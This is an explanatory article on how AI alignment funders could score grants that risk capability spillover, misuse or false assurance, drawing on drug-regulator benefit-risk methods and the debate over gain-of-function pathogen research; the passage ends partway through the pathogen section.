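# How funders can score alignment proposals that might do more harm than good

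## Alignment grants that could do harm, and how funders score them now

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their designers and users intend. Some of it is about how to teach a model a task without also teaching it to cheat or deceive. Other work is about checking models, for example with tests that try to provoke bad behaviour before release, or tools for reading what goes on inside a model. AI companies do a good deal of this research, and foundations, governments and small charitable funds pay for much of the rest through grants. A well-meant alignment project can make the danger from AI worse, a problem that funders of malaria nets mostly don't have.

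The largest of these funders is Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running digest of who pays for this work, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at about $400 million in 2025 and projects $1 billion for 2026. Both figures are best guesses from public information.

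Alignment funding could grow much larger, because the seven founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have pledged to give away 80% of their equity in the company. In October, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its valuation on the last private share price. After the company's stock-market debut in November, *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) valued the pledge at $112 billion, using the offer price. The founders can revoke the pledges and have not settled who will receive the money, so alignment research may see little of it. But 1% of $112 billion would exceed what Coefficient Giving may spend on AI safety in 2026. EA Funds, which runs several charitable funds, is already planning for a large influx of money before there are enough organisations to spend it. If that happens, funders will consider proposals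 they would once have turned down for lack of money, and some of those will be risky.

### Backfire, and a formula for it

A grant backfires when the funded project leaves the world worse off than it would have been without the grant. This differs from failure, because a project that produces nothing usually wastes only the money and some people's time.

A safety project can do harm in four main ways. The first is capability spillover, where some of the results make AI systems more powerful or more profitable rather than safer. The second is misuse, where someone uses the project's method to cause harm. The third is false assurance, where people become more confident in a system's safety than the evidence supports, which can lead a developer to release a system it should have held back. The fourth is drawing talent or legitimacy to risky developers, for example by training people who then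 build the most powerful systems for a careless company.

Misuse is perhaps the least obvious of these, because it can come from work intended to make AI safer. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical safety research, includes jailbreaks among its favourite topics. Jailbreaks are inputs that get an AI system to pursue goals its developers clearly tried to rule out. Researchers look for them so that developers can fix them, but an attacker who reads the paper before they are fixed can use the same inputs. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on getting AI systems to cooperate with each other and with people, sees the same problem in its own field. Understanding other agents well can help an AI deceive them as well as cooperate with them, and an AI that can commit itself to keeping a promise can also commit itself to carrying out a threat.

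The natural way to put the good and the bad together is an expected value, meaning the average result over all the ways things could go, with likelier outcomes counting for more:

> expected value = (chance of success × benefit) − sum over routes of (chance of backfire × harm)

A few points about how to read this. "Chance of backfire" here goes route by route: it is the chance that this particular route does its damage, whether or not the project's benefits turn out to be larger. The routes need not exclude each other, and a project can succeed and do harm at once. The sum is still correct in that case, provided the harms simply add up. (They might not. Extra capability could be worse in a world that has also become complacent.)

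A grant's benefit and harm are both counterfactual, meaning that each is the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it. If another laboratory would publish the same method a year later anyway, the grant adds only about a year of the benefit and a year of the harm, and a reviewer who counts the whole of either overstates the grant's effect.

In one invented proposal, a small team wants to publish a searchable archive of alignment experiments that didn't work. In another, a strong researcher wants to develop a training method that would make models follow complicated instructions far more faithfully. The units are arbitrary but the same for both.

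| | Archive of failed experiments | New training method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of success × benefit | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | 0.3 × 40 = 12 |
| Capability spillover: chance × harm | 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 | 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 |
| False assurance: chance × harm | none | 0.1 × 10 = 1 |
| Expected value | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The two grants have the same total but very different risks. If success and the harms are independent, the archive has a 0.5% chance of leaving the world worse off, and then only slightly. The training method has a 23% chance of leaving it worse off and a 29% chance of leaving it better off. In the remaining cases, the training method's net effect is zero, nearly always because it neither succeeds nor does harm.

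The second score is also much more sensitive to error. If the true chance of capability spillover is twice what the reviewers estimated for both grants, the archive's score falls from 3.5 to 3.4 and the training method's falls from 3.5 to −4. A funder who sees only the two totals can't tell which grant depends on a guess about spillover, and so doesn't know which one to spend another week checking.

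### What funders ask for today

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) has published the fullest account of how a funder scores proposals. It makes small grants and has given just under $35 million through more than 820 of them since 2017, according to EA Funds. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like*, from August 2023, describes the procedure. One manager takes charge of an application, assesses its benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers may then add their own scores. The fund makes the grant if the average passes a threshold.

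That threshold has changed with the fund's bank balance. It was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5, and by August 2023 the managers had raised it to 2.9 because donations were low and good applications plentiful. This is a sensible way to ration money, but it means the threshold doesn't show how much danger the fund will accept, and weaker projects of every kind get funded when the fund has more money.

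The managers say they mostly score how likely a grant is to deserve funding and don't try to track explicit cost-effectiveness. They also don't score an application precisely if it is clearly above or below the bar. That works for deciding what to fund, since −1 and −4 both lead to rejection, but it means low scores don't reliably distinguish harmful proposals from weak ones.

Averaging can also hide a serious objection. If four managers each give a proposal a 3, it averages 3 and passes a threshold of 2.9. It gets the same average if three managers give it a 5 and the fourth, having noticed something alarming, gives it a −3. Presumably the fourth manager would speak up and the others would listen, but the proposal would pass even if they didn't.

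The Long-Term Future Fund's managers announced in August 2026 that they were closing it (*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*). Some of them plan to continue making grants through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which uses the same scale and averaging, with a threshold "likely" between 2.5 and 3. *Our grantmaking process* says this fund also tries to screen out grants with a high enough probability of large downside risks. It is particularly concerned about work that could speed up AI progress considerably (capability spillover) and "safety-washing", its term for work that makes dangerous AI look safe and so breeds complacency (false assurance). The fund does not say how high the probability must be, or how the screen and the score fit together.

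EA Funds has set up the Transformative AI Fund as a successor to the Long-Term Future Fund. In its launch announcement, the fund warns donors that most grants will return little or nothing and that a few big successes will have to make up for the rest. Venture capitalists think about their portfolios the same way, but they can lose no more than they invest. The announcement does not discuss grants that do more harm than good.

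Other funders give harm a heading of its own. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Assessment Criteria* are impact, tractability, neglectedness, risk and cost-effectiveness. Under risk, reviewers consider whether a project might have harmful consequences, such as helping somebody develop more dangerous systems, and whether the applicants are managing that possibility properly. The neglectedness criterion also does some of the work, perhaps by accident. It concerns whether similar research would happen soon without the grant, and the foundation warns that proposals with a lot of commercial value are less likely to do well on it. Commercial value is often a sign of capability spillover, so a reviewer who marks it down will tend to mark down the risky projects too. (Strictly, if a company would have done the work anyway, then the grant adds less harm as well as less benefit.)

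The US National Science Foundation set the scope of its safety programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, to exclude proposals whose safety benefit comes mainly from better results on ordinary performance measures, such as accuracy on standard tasks. This stops applicants from relabelling capability research as safety research. But the wording does not clearly exclude a tool that shows how models work, even though such a tool might help the people building models more than the people checking them. Nor does it clearly exclude research that makes a model better at recognising its own situation, for instance whether someone is testing it.

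AI Safety Camp, a programme in which a research lead recruits a small team for a project, asks about harm most directly. Its proposal template has a section on downsides, where applicants must consider whether their project could turn out "net negative for the world", for example by advancing AI capabilities. The organisers want this section to cover how the project could make things worse, not steps that proved harder than planned, and they accept that some projects couldn't make things worse. The question is a good one, but the person answering it wants the project to go ahead and has probably spent less time imagining its misuse than its success.

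The two biggest programmes of recent years asked applicants for less. The Alignment Project is a fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with partners that include OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. The institute reports in *The Alignment Project* that it awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in the first round, and it does not expect to run a similar programme in 2026. Reviewers assessed whether a proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team could deliver it. The institute's *How to apply* mentions risk only under feasibility, alongside technical and logistical matters, where most applicants would take it to mean the risk that the project fails. The first-stage form, set out in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, has fields for the problem, deliverables, timeline and budget, but none for possible harm.

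Someone may have asked about harm later, since shortlisted applicants worked on a fuller proposal with an expert from the institute, and coalition partners could score applications by their own criteria. But the programme also offered venture capital to speed up commercial alignment products. Offering this without asking about spillover is odd, and it is close to the opposite of the Cooperative AI Foundation's wariness about commercial value.

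Coefficient Giving planned to spend roughly $40 million through its 2025 call. Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest. Those who advanced supplied research plans, a timeline, a budget and a description of their organisation, and for larger grants the staff wanted to discuss their "biggest concerns and uncertainties". Harm could come up in that conversation, but the published instructions don't ask applicants to address it. Application forms are also a poor guide to this funder because it finds most of its grants through its own research. Outsiders therefore know least about how the largest funder weighs harm. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving says that it provides a large share of the field's philanthropic funding and that other funders could correct its blind spots.

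The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets most of its money from the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, uses its own rule to allocate grants.

### A 60% chance of doing good

One manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, speaking personally and not for the fund, doubted that anyone can find actions aimed at the long-term future with much more than a 60 or 70% chance of being net positive. The manager warned against relying on the exact percentages. The comments were a reply to a would-be donor who worried that AI safety was really a front for advancing AI, and the manager agreed that advancing capabilities more than safety was the most obvious way for the fund's projects to go wrong.

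The fund's official policy is to refuse any project it believes to be net harmful in expectation, however much money it has. This is compatible with the remark, because the policy is about the average outcome and the remark is about how often the outcome is good. The two can differ widely: the invented training method has a clearly positive expected value but less than one chance in three of improving anything.

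A fund that makes hundreds of grants can't rely on the good and the bad averaging out, because the grants aren't independent. As the manager pointed out, the same people chose them on the same view of the world. If 100 grants were independent, and each did one unit of good with probability 60% and one unit of harm otherwise, the chance that the whole portfolio did net harm would be only about 2%.

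Suppose instead that this view has a two in three chance of being right. If it is right, each grant has a 75% chance of doing good, and if it is wrong, each has only a 30% chance. Each grant still has a 60% chance of doing good overall, but the portfolio now has about a one in three chance of doing net harm, and making more grants of the same kind doesn't reduce that chance. The manager also worried that one unexpectedly terrible grant could cancel everything the good ones had achieved.

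Past experience does not yet help much here. The manager conceded that the fund had not tracked its harmful grants very well and could not list its ten worst, though it was working on this.

A score of 3 out of 5 doesn't record how likely the reviewer thought spillover was, or how large they thought the benefit and harms would be. Even if the reviewer had a specific probability in mind, nobody can later check whether the things they considered 25% likely happened about a quarter of the time. When one manager gives a 5 and another a −3, they may disagree about whether a method will leak into commercial products, or they may agree that it will but disagree about how bad that would be. Different evidence would settle each dispute, and the fund can't tell from the scores alone which evidence it needs.

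Donors also can't apply their own weights to a single net score. Many would say that a unit of harm should count for more than a unit of benefit. If harm counts double, the archive of failed experiments still scores 3.4, but the training method scores −5.

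## How drug regulators weigh benefits against harms

Drug regulators face the same problem as funders but have far better data. Almost any drug that works also hurts some of the people who take it, so regulators can't reject every drug that does harm. They have to decide whether a drug's benefits outweigh its harms and defend that decision to companies, doctors and patients. Over the past fifteen years or so, the American and European agencies have developed ways of recording the parts of this judgement separately, so that people who disagree with a decision can see which part they dispute.

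Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, is a useful example of how these methods work. It greatly reduces relapses, but in rare cases it leads to PML, a brain infection that causes severe disability and often death. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug in 2004. Sales stopped in 2005 because of PML and resumed in 2006 under strict safety conditions after patients demanded the drug back. European regulators approved it in 2006 and opened a review in October 2009 as more cases came in. By the end of the review there were 31 confirmed cases worldwide, and the regulators kept the drug on sale.

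In *IMI WP5 Report 1:b:iv Benefit-Risk Wave 1 case study report*, Nixon, Nguyen and colleagues (2013) used this history to test several methods, without aiming to reopen the decisions. They worked for PROTECT, a European research partnership of regulators, universities and drug companies.

### The American framework

To approve a drug, the FDA must find substantial evidence that it works and must judge that its benefits outweigh its risks. A 2012 law required the agency to adopt a structured framework for weighing the two, but left the criteria for approval as they were. The framework appears in FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), the agency's guidance for drug companies. It is a table with four rows and two columns, followed by an overall conclusion. Filled in briefly for natalizumab, with figures from Nixon and colleagues, it would look something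 like this:

| | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analysis of condition | Multiple sclerosis usually begins between the ages of 20 and 40. Attacks come and go, and disability builds up. | The disease is serious enough to justify some dangerous treatments. |
| Current treatment options | Older drugs reduce relapses, but the benefit is modest. | Patients whose disease stays active have few alternatives. |
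| Benefit | Over about two years, 28% of patients on the drug relapsed, against 54% on placebo. | The benefit is large and the evidence for it is good. |
| Risk and risk management | About 1.5 patients in 1,000 develop PML, and the risk rises after two years of treatment. | The harm is rare but grave. Doctors and patients must know the symptoms. |

Regulators might then conclude that the benefits overall outweigh the risks for patients with highly active disease, as the European regulators did.

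This table has no scores or weights. Its main virtue is that every row shows the doubts beside the conclusions, including the rows about the disease and the existing treatments. Those two rows affect how much harm the FDA will accept. The agency tolerates more risk and uncertainty when a disease is serious and patients have no other treatment. It tolerates less when many safer treatments exist, or when the drug is a preventive medicine for healthy people.

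The agency also judges the drug for the whole group of intended patients. It may refuse a drug that some patients want if it expects more harm than good overall and nobody can tell in advance who will benefit. For some drugs, such as opioid painkillers, it also counts the harm to other people who might misuse them.

### PrOACT-URL and the effects table

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has explored more quantitative methods. In EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project Work package 4 report* (2012), a project team recommends a procedure adapted from a general guide to decision-making. It goes by the unlovely name of PrOACT-URL, after the initials of its eight steps:

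1. Problem: state the decision, who makes it and how serious the disease is.
2. Objectives: list the good and bad effects that matter, and define a measure for each.
3. Alternatives: list the options, such as the drug at two doses, a placebo and an older drug.
4. Consequences: record how each option performs on each effect.
5. Trade-offs: judge the balance between the good and bad effects.
6. Uncertainty: work out how far doubts about the evidence weaken that balance.
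7. Risk tolerance: decide how much risk is acceptable for this product, and why.
8. Linked decisions: check the decision against similar past ones, and consider what precedent it sets.

IMI-PROTECT's *PrOACT-URL Framework* describes how the project's team followed these steps to compare natalizumab with a placebo and two older drugs. The team skipped the steps on risk tolerance and linked decisions because they were only testing a method. A funder could not skip them, since approving one grant with a 25% chance of capability spillover makes the next one harder to refuse.

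The fourth step produces an effects table, which puts every important benefit and harm on a page or so. The project team illustrated it with vandetanib, a drug for thyroid cancer that surgeons can't remove. This is a shortened version:

| Effect | Worst | Best | Placebo | Vandetanib | Remaining doubts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median time before the cancer progresses or the patient dies (months) | 0 | 60 | 19.3 | 30.5 | The trial included very few patients without a particular mutation. |
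| Tumours shrink substantially (% of patients) | 0 | 100 | 13 | 45 | |
| Severe diarrhoea (% of patients) | 100 | 0 | 2.0 | 10.8 | |
| Severe heart-rhythm problems (% of patients) | 100 | 0 | 1.0 | 13.4 | Follow-up was short for a long treatment, so worse heart problems may appear. |
| Severe infections (% of patients) | 100 | 0 | 36.4 | 49.8 | |

The EMA team's rule is to give an effect a row only if it could appreciably change the balance of benefits and harms. They suggest starting with too many effects and dropping those that turn out not to matter. The "worst" and "best" columns become essential when somebody wants to assign weights.

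An effects table can also include a harm that nobody has seen yet. For belimumab, a lupus drug, the team added a row for potential serious side effects because the way the drug works could make infections more likely. They had no rate for these, so they scored them by judgement from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). The placebo got 100, the low dose 90 and the high dose 0. This is the closest regulators come to a funder's guess about spillover. Readers can tell that the scores did not come from a trial because "judgement" appears in the units column.

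### Turning the table into a score

Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) reduces an effects table to one score for each option:

> score = sum over effects of (weight × value)

The value measures how well the option does on one effect, from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). The weights add up to 1, so an option with a value of 100 on every effect would score 100. If an effect is uncertain, assessors also multiply by its probability.

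EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project Work package 3 report* (2011) works through the method for Drug X, an invented arthritis drug. Converting a measurement to a value takes some clinical judgement. For cancers, the scale runs from 0 to 2% of patients. A rate of zero is worth 100 points, 0.5% is worth 50, 1% is worth 20 and 2% is worth none, so the drug loses most of its points for the first few cancers. For most other effects, the project team found that a straight line was good enough.

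The weights are harder to set because they depend on how much each outcome changes as well as which outcome matters more. Everybody would say deaths matter more than arthritis symptoms, but a tiny increase in deaths might be worth accepting for a huge improvement in symptoms. In swing weighting, assessors compare the full swing from the worst to the best point on each scale, judging both how big each swing is and how much they care about it.

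For Drug X, the assessors weighted the benefits first. The biggest swing was in the share of patients whose arthritis improved by 70%, from none to all of them, so they gave it a weight of 100. They gave 70 to improvement by 50%, 40 to improvement by 20%, and 100 to preventing joint damage, for a total of 310. They then weighted the harms the same way, with deaths the heaviest at 100 and a total of 231. Finally, they compared the biggest swing from each group, deaths and 70% improvement. They found this difficult but settled on "about equal". After rescaling, the benefits had 57.3% of the weight and the harms 42.7%.

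That last judgement implies that the assessors considered 3 deaths per 100 patients as important as 100 patients improving by 70%, because the deaths scale ran from 0 to 3% of patients. If both scales are straight lines, one death counts as much as about 33 such improvements. Readers need to know a scale's range to interpret its weight. If the deaths scale had run from 0 to 6% and the assessors had mistakenly kept the same weight, one death would have counted as much as only about 17 improvements.

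The lower dose of Drug X scored 55, the higher dose 50 and the placebo 44. The placebo would come first only if the harms had about 74% of the weight, so people with quite different values could still prefer the drug. The ranking was more sensitive to the evidence. Moving the joint-damage results by one standard deviation, against the drug and in favour of the placebo, put the placebo ahead.

The example also has a flaw that funders could easily copy. A patient who improves by 70% has also improved by 50% and by 20%, so the model counts that patient three times. The facilitator asked about this, and the assessors kept the weights because the balance between symptoms and joint damage seemed realistic to them.

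### Natalizumab in numbers

For natalizumab, Nixon and colleagues got their weights from two representatives of a European multiple sclerosis patients' organisation. They asked the two to answer as a regulator would on behalf of patients, but the representatives felt unable to do that and gave their own values.

The team used a full MCDA and a simpler version for effects that a patient either has or doesn't have. In the simpler version, each effect contributes its weight times the difference in the share of patients who experience it. The rates below are per 1,000 patients over two years, and the PML rate is from after approval.

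| Effect | Placebo | Natalizumab | Weight (%) | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one relapse | 540 | 280 | 3.9 | +1.014 |
| Disability gets worse | 230 | 110 | 5.6 | +0.672 |
| Infusion reactions | 180 | 236 | 2.8 | −0.157 |
| Raised liver enzymes | 40 | 50 | 11.2 | −0.112 |
| PML | 0 | 1.5 | 55.9 | −0.084 |
| Serious herpes infections | 70 | 80 | 6.7 | −0.067 |
| Allergic reactions | 40 | 90 | 1.1 | −0.055 |
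| Total | | | | +1.211 |

(The weights shown don't add up to 100 because some went to effects that did not differ between the groups, or that the team left out of this calculation.)

In this analysis, the drug's benefits far outweigh its harms. The total was 1.239 at the PML rate the team estimated for the time of approval, 1 in 1,000. When the rate rose by half, the total fell by only about 2%. PML would need to reach 12 cases per 1,000 to cancel the benefit for disability, or 18 to cancel the benefit for relapses. It would need to reach about 23 per 1,000, roughly fifteen times the observed rate, to cancel all the benefits.

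But the representatives may have given PML too little weight. They valued avoiding one case about as much as preventing ten patients' disability from getting worse. The team calculated that the 2005 withdrawal implied a figure of about 60 patients. In IMI-PROTECT's *MCDA (Deterministic)*, the drug still comes out ahead in the full model with this higher weight and twice the PML rate. The simpler sum also stays positive, but it falls from 1.2 to about 0.3. The project's notes, *What are the lessons learned?*, record that regulators and patients began with very different perspectives on this drug.

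Some of the other weights are hard to believe. They imply that a worsening of one patient's lasting disability is only as bad as two patients having infusion reactions. The representatives weren't asked to compare those two effects; the ratio was calculated from their comparisons of each effect with PML. Nixon and colleagues point out that people struggle to compare anything with a very rare disaster, so errors in those comparisons affect the other weights. The likely error here counts against the drug, because a higher weight on disability would increase its lead.

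PML has more than half of the total weight but contributes only about half as much harm as infusion reactions. Yet drugs usually leave the market because of rare, grave harms like PML. Nixon and colleagues noticed that breaking the decision into parts gives such harms less importance than weighing everything in one's head. They could not say which method is right. People tend to exaggerate the chance of rare events, which favours the calculation, but the weights may also have been too low. A funder who scores a small chance of a catastrophe will face the same dispute, which more precise scores won't settle.

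### When nobody agrees on the weights

Stochastic multi-criteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) compares options without agreed weights. A computer draws thousands of sets of weights at random, scores the options with each set, and counts how often each option scores highest. It can also draw the size of each effect from a range instead of using a single best estimate.

For example, if natalizumab's effects are fixed at the rates in the table and every way of dividing the weight among them is equally likely, the drug beats the placebo with 83% of the possible sets of weights. Someone who picked their values at random would therefore prefer natalizumab 83% of the time. This figure is not the probability that the drug is good for patients.

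Nobody picks their values at random, though. Half of these sets give allergic reactions more weight than PML, an often fatal brain infection. PML is also so rare that it hardly ever decides the result, and leaving it out raises the figure by less than half a percentage point. Every scale here runs from 0 to 100% of patients, and a much narrower scale for PML would give it far more influence. An analyst can improve the method by accepting only sets in which PML has the largest weight, or in which one case counts for at least ten cases of worsening disability. A funder using this method for grants would need similar limits, or a small chance of disaster would have almost no effect on the result.

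PROTECT also tried SMAA on telithromycin, an antibiotic whose main risks emerged after it went on sale. In 2007 the FDA removed acute sinusitis and flare-ups of chronic bronchitis from the drug's approved uses. Hughes, Waddingham and colleagues report in *Recommendations for the methodology and visualisation techniques* that the PROTECT team looked at both the original approval and this restriction. The team used ranges of data as well as single estimates, and ran simulations to see how statistical uncertainty affected the balance of benefits and harms.

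The telithromycin team had to assume that the drug's effects were independent of each other and did not know how much this mattered. The assumption is even less plausible for AI research, because a training method that works very well is more likely to spread to commercial products than one that barely works. This correlation changes the chance that the grant does more harm than good, but not its expected value.

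The choice of weights sometimes determines the result. In PROTECT's study of the obesity drug rimonabant, the balance between benefits and risks depended on whose preferences the team used. A funder with several reviewers should therefore keep each reviewer's weights separate.

### Evidence that structure helps

The European agency tested MCDA with regulators in France, the UK, the Netherlands, Germany and Spain. Each national agency chose a drug that was under review, and four to six of its assessors and experts spent a day building a model with an outside facilitator. Participants rated their existing process on 20 questions in the morning, and the workshop on the same questions in the afternoon.

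Nineteen people completed both questionnaires. The EMA team reports that the average rating rose on all 20 questions, by 1.12 points overall on a seven-point scale. The largest rise, 2.95 points, was for how easily participants could test the effect of different perspectives on the result. Participants also thought the models were much better at showing the effect of uncertainty.

These results are encouraging, but they are opinions that the people who ran the workshops collected at the end of a day's work. The agencies had picked drugs they thought would suit the method, and the participants already knew their drugs well, which is partly why they could finish a model in a day. Most importantly, the workshops ran alongside the real assessments without affecting them, so they aren't evidence that a model changed or improved a decision.

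PROTECT's case studies can't show it either, because they re-examined decisions that regulators had already made. Both natalizumab analyses supported the European regulators' decision to keep the drug on sale. That is mildly reassuring, but the two analyses used the same data and weights and nearly the same method. It is also unclear how often companies have included such models in real applications, or whether the models influenced the outcome.

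There is somewhat better evidence that structure makes reasoning clearer. In interviews early in the European project, 55 staff at the national agencies meant quite different things by "benefit" and "risk". In 2009 the EMA began to separate good effects, bad effects and uncertainties in its assessment reports. The EMA team, who had recommended the change, say it made the reports clearer and more complete. The workshops also turned up effects that assessors had never properly defined in writing, including, in a couple of cases, the main measure of whether the drug worked.

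There is little evidence that these methods lead to better decisions. A good test would be to give two groups of assessors the same past applications, have only one group use the method, and compare how well each group predicts the harms that later emerged.

### Why most assessments stop at a table

The FDA regards weighing benefits against risks as a subjective judgement that no calculation can replace. It considers a descriptive table adequate in many cases. Further analysis may help when the trade-offs are complex or the uncertainties are large or unexpected, and the results may inform the decision but do not determine it. The agency warns that such analysis can't make up for serious gaps in a company's research.

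PROTECT reached a similar view after reviewing 47 methods and running eight case studies. Hughes and colleagues think a simple descriptive framework could be enough for most decisions. They advise adding numbers when the balance is unclear, many benefits and risks conflict, or the people affected differ greatly in how much risk they would accept. The EMA team likewise consider a full model most useful for difficult or contentious drugs, where the decision could go either way.

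A model takes time to build, and it won't change the decision when a drug is obviously good or bad. Using numbers also means somebody has to decide whose values count, and patients, doctors, companies and regulators may all give different weights. With a table, they can discuss the same facts before they argue about the weights.

A funder could divide its work the same way. The invented archive of failed experiments from the previous section needs only a few lines in a table, because no plausible weight on its harms would make them outweigh its benefits. The training method is worth modeling because its score depends heavily on a guess about spillover.

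### What funders don't have

All of these methods start from data that a funder mostly lacks. In the main natalizumab trial, researchers followed 942 patients, some on the drug and some on a placebo, and the difference between the groups is a good estimate of what the drug did. A funder sees only what happened after the grant and has to guess what would have happened without it. A drug company must also supply evidence before it can sell the drug, while a researcher asks for money to produce the evidence.

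Funders also lack a denominator for calculating how often safety projects cause harm. When regulators approved natalizumab in Europe, there had been three cases of PML in about 4,500 patient-years of treatment. Even then, Nixon and colleagues weren't sure how many patients that represented, so they averaged two calculations and got a risk of 1 in 1,000. By May 2011 regulators had an estimate of 1.51 per 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.27 to 1.79. Suppose a funder can name three safety projects that sped up dangerous AI systems. It might divide by 30 projects or by 3,000, depending on which ones it counts as similar, and it has no equivalent of a patient count to help it choose.

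A drug is meant for a defined group of patients, so regulators could limit natalizumab to people with highly active disease. Those patients stood to gain the most, bore the risk themselves, and could decide whether to accept it. A funder who pays for a published AI method can't choose who uses it, and the harm may fall on people who have never heard of the project and didn't agree to the risk. The FDA's treatment of opioids is therefore a closer parallel than its treatment of most drugs.

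The harms to patients are also mostly separate events. If 10,000 people take natalizumab, about 15 will develop PML, and the rest still get whatever benefit the drug gives them. If a grant helps a careless company build a dangerous system, everybody faces that danger at once. The average result for a drug therefore describes what will happen across many patients quite well, but a single grant may turn out nothing like the average of its possible results.

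Regulators broadly agree about how bad multiple sclerosis is, but funders and their advisers disagree enormously about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe if nobody makes the grant. That likelihood corresponds to the first row of the FDA's table, which covers the severity of the condition, and it affects how much risk is worth taking. Two reviewers could agree on every effect of a project and still disagree about funding it, because one thinks a catastrophe is much more likely than the other does.

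Finally, doctors report side effects. They could diagnose PML, so regulators could count the cases as they came in. Alignment grants have no comparable system. A company that uses a safety researcher's training method doesn't have to tell the funder, and may not know how much the method helped. False assurance is even harder to detect, because a misleading safety test looks like a good one until something goes wrong. When regulators learn of a harm, they can also restrict the drug or take it off the market, whereas a funder can stop paying for a project but can't withdraw a method that other people have already read.

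## How governments have reviewed research on dangerous pathogens

Some research on dangerous viruses aims to prevent a pandemic but could start one. The US government pays for much of this work, and since 2011 it has struggled to decide which projects to fund. It is in much the same position as an alignment funder, because it has to judge a project before seeing any results, and most of the people the project could harm never agreed to the risk.

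The arguments are mostly about gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus or microbe a new ability, such as spreading more easily, to learn what nature might produce. In 2011 the virologists Ron Fouchier, in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, in Wisconsin and Tokyo, each tried to publish experiments that had made bird flu spread more easily between mammals. Bird flu had killed more than half the people known to have caught it but rarely passed from one person to another. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, both projects drew on a single grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* recounts that the government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) considered the projects only after the teams had submitted their papers. By then the viruses existed,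 and the board could only advise against publication.

Flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in early 2012, which lasted more than eight months. In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. Eighteen NIH projects may have fit that description. During the pause, the NSABB was to advise on a lasting policy, and NIH hired a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits of such experiments.

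### From a laboratory accident to expected deaths

Two months into the pause, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the danger, starting from US accident records. Laboratories working with tightly regulated pathogens had reported four infections of workers at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or a 0.2% chance of an infection per laboratory per year. They multiplied this by the chance that the infection would spread worldwide, which they estimated with simple models at 5% to 60%, and then by the number of people a flu pandemic might kill.

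| | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a laboratory infection, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance that it spreads worldwide | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of causing a pandemic, per laboratory-year | 0.01% | 0.12% |
| Share of 7 billion people who catch it | 24% | 38% |
| Share of those who die | 1% | 60% |
| Deaths in the pandemic | 17 million | 1.6 billion |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | 1,700 | 1.9 million |

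(The paper printed 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths in the pandemic, but its own inputs give the totals in the table.)

The high estimate is about 1,100 times the low one, mainly because nobody knows how deadly such a virus would be or how often an infection would get out of control. Lipsitch and Inglesby also used a second accident record, from the laboratories of one NIH institute, where staff had three infections in 634,500 hours of work. That is an infection rate of about 1% per full-time worker per year, which gives an estimate of between 10,000 and 10 million expected deaths per worker-year.

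Fouchier replied in January 2015. Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, kept the multiplication but argued that historical averages are a poor guide to a laboratory with far stricter precautions. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he put the starting rate for viruses below 1 in 70,000 per worker per year. He then reduced it for each precaution. With ten people working in the laboratory, his estimate differs from Lipsitch and Inglesby's as follows:

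| Fouchier's change | Divides the risk by about |
| --- | --- |
| Lower starting rate of infection | 14 |
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccinating the workers | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 |
| A treated worker gives off less virus | 100 |
| Quarantine | 100 |
| The virus has adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 |
| All together | 40 million |

Fouchier concluded that a worker would catch the virus and pass it on less than once in 33 billion years. Even if every such case caused the worst pandemic in the first table, the expected toll would be about 0.05 deaths per laboratory-year, compared with Lipsitch and Inglesby's 1.9 million. Using Lipsitch and Inglesby's second accident record, the two sides' probabilities differ by a factor of about 2 billion.

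The result depends mostly on three round numbers, a factor of 10 for general precautions and two factors of 100. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had measured the effect of the general precautions, and he assumed a factor of at least 10. For quarantine, he assumed that an exposed worker would meet at most one other person, rather than about 100.

In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) called Fouchier's figure of 10 arbitrary and thought his first figure of 100 should be more like 5 to 8. Both of his figures of 100 also depend on somebody noticing the infection in time. Many workers in the accident record already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so Fouchier was partly counting the same protection twice. His precautions also protect only people in his own laboratory. In three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control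 and Prevention, staff had sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory, believing it was safe.

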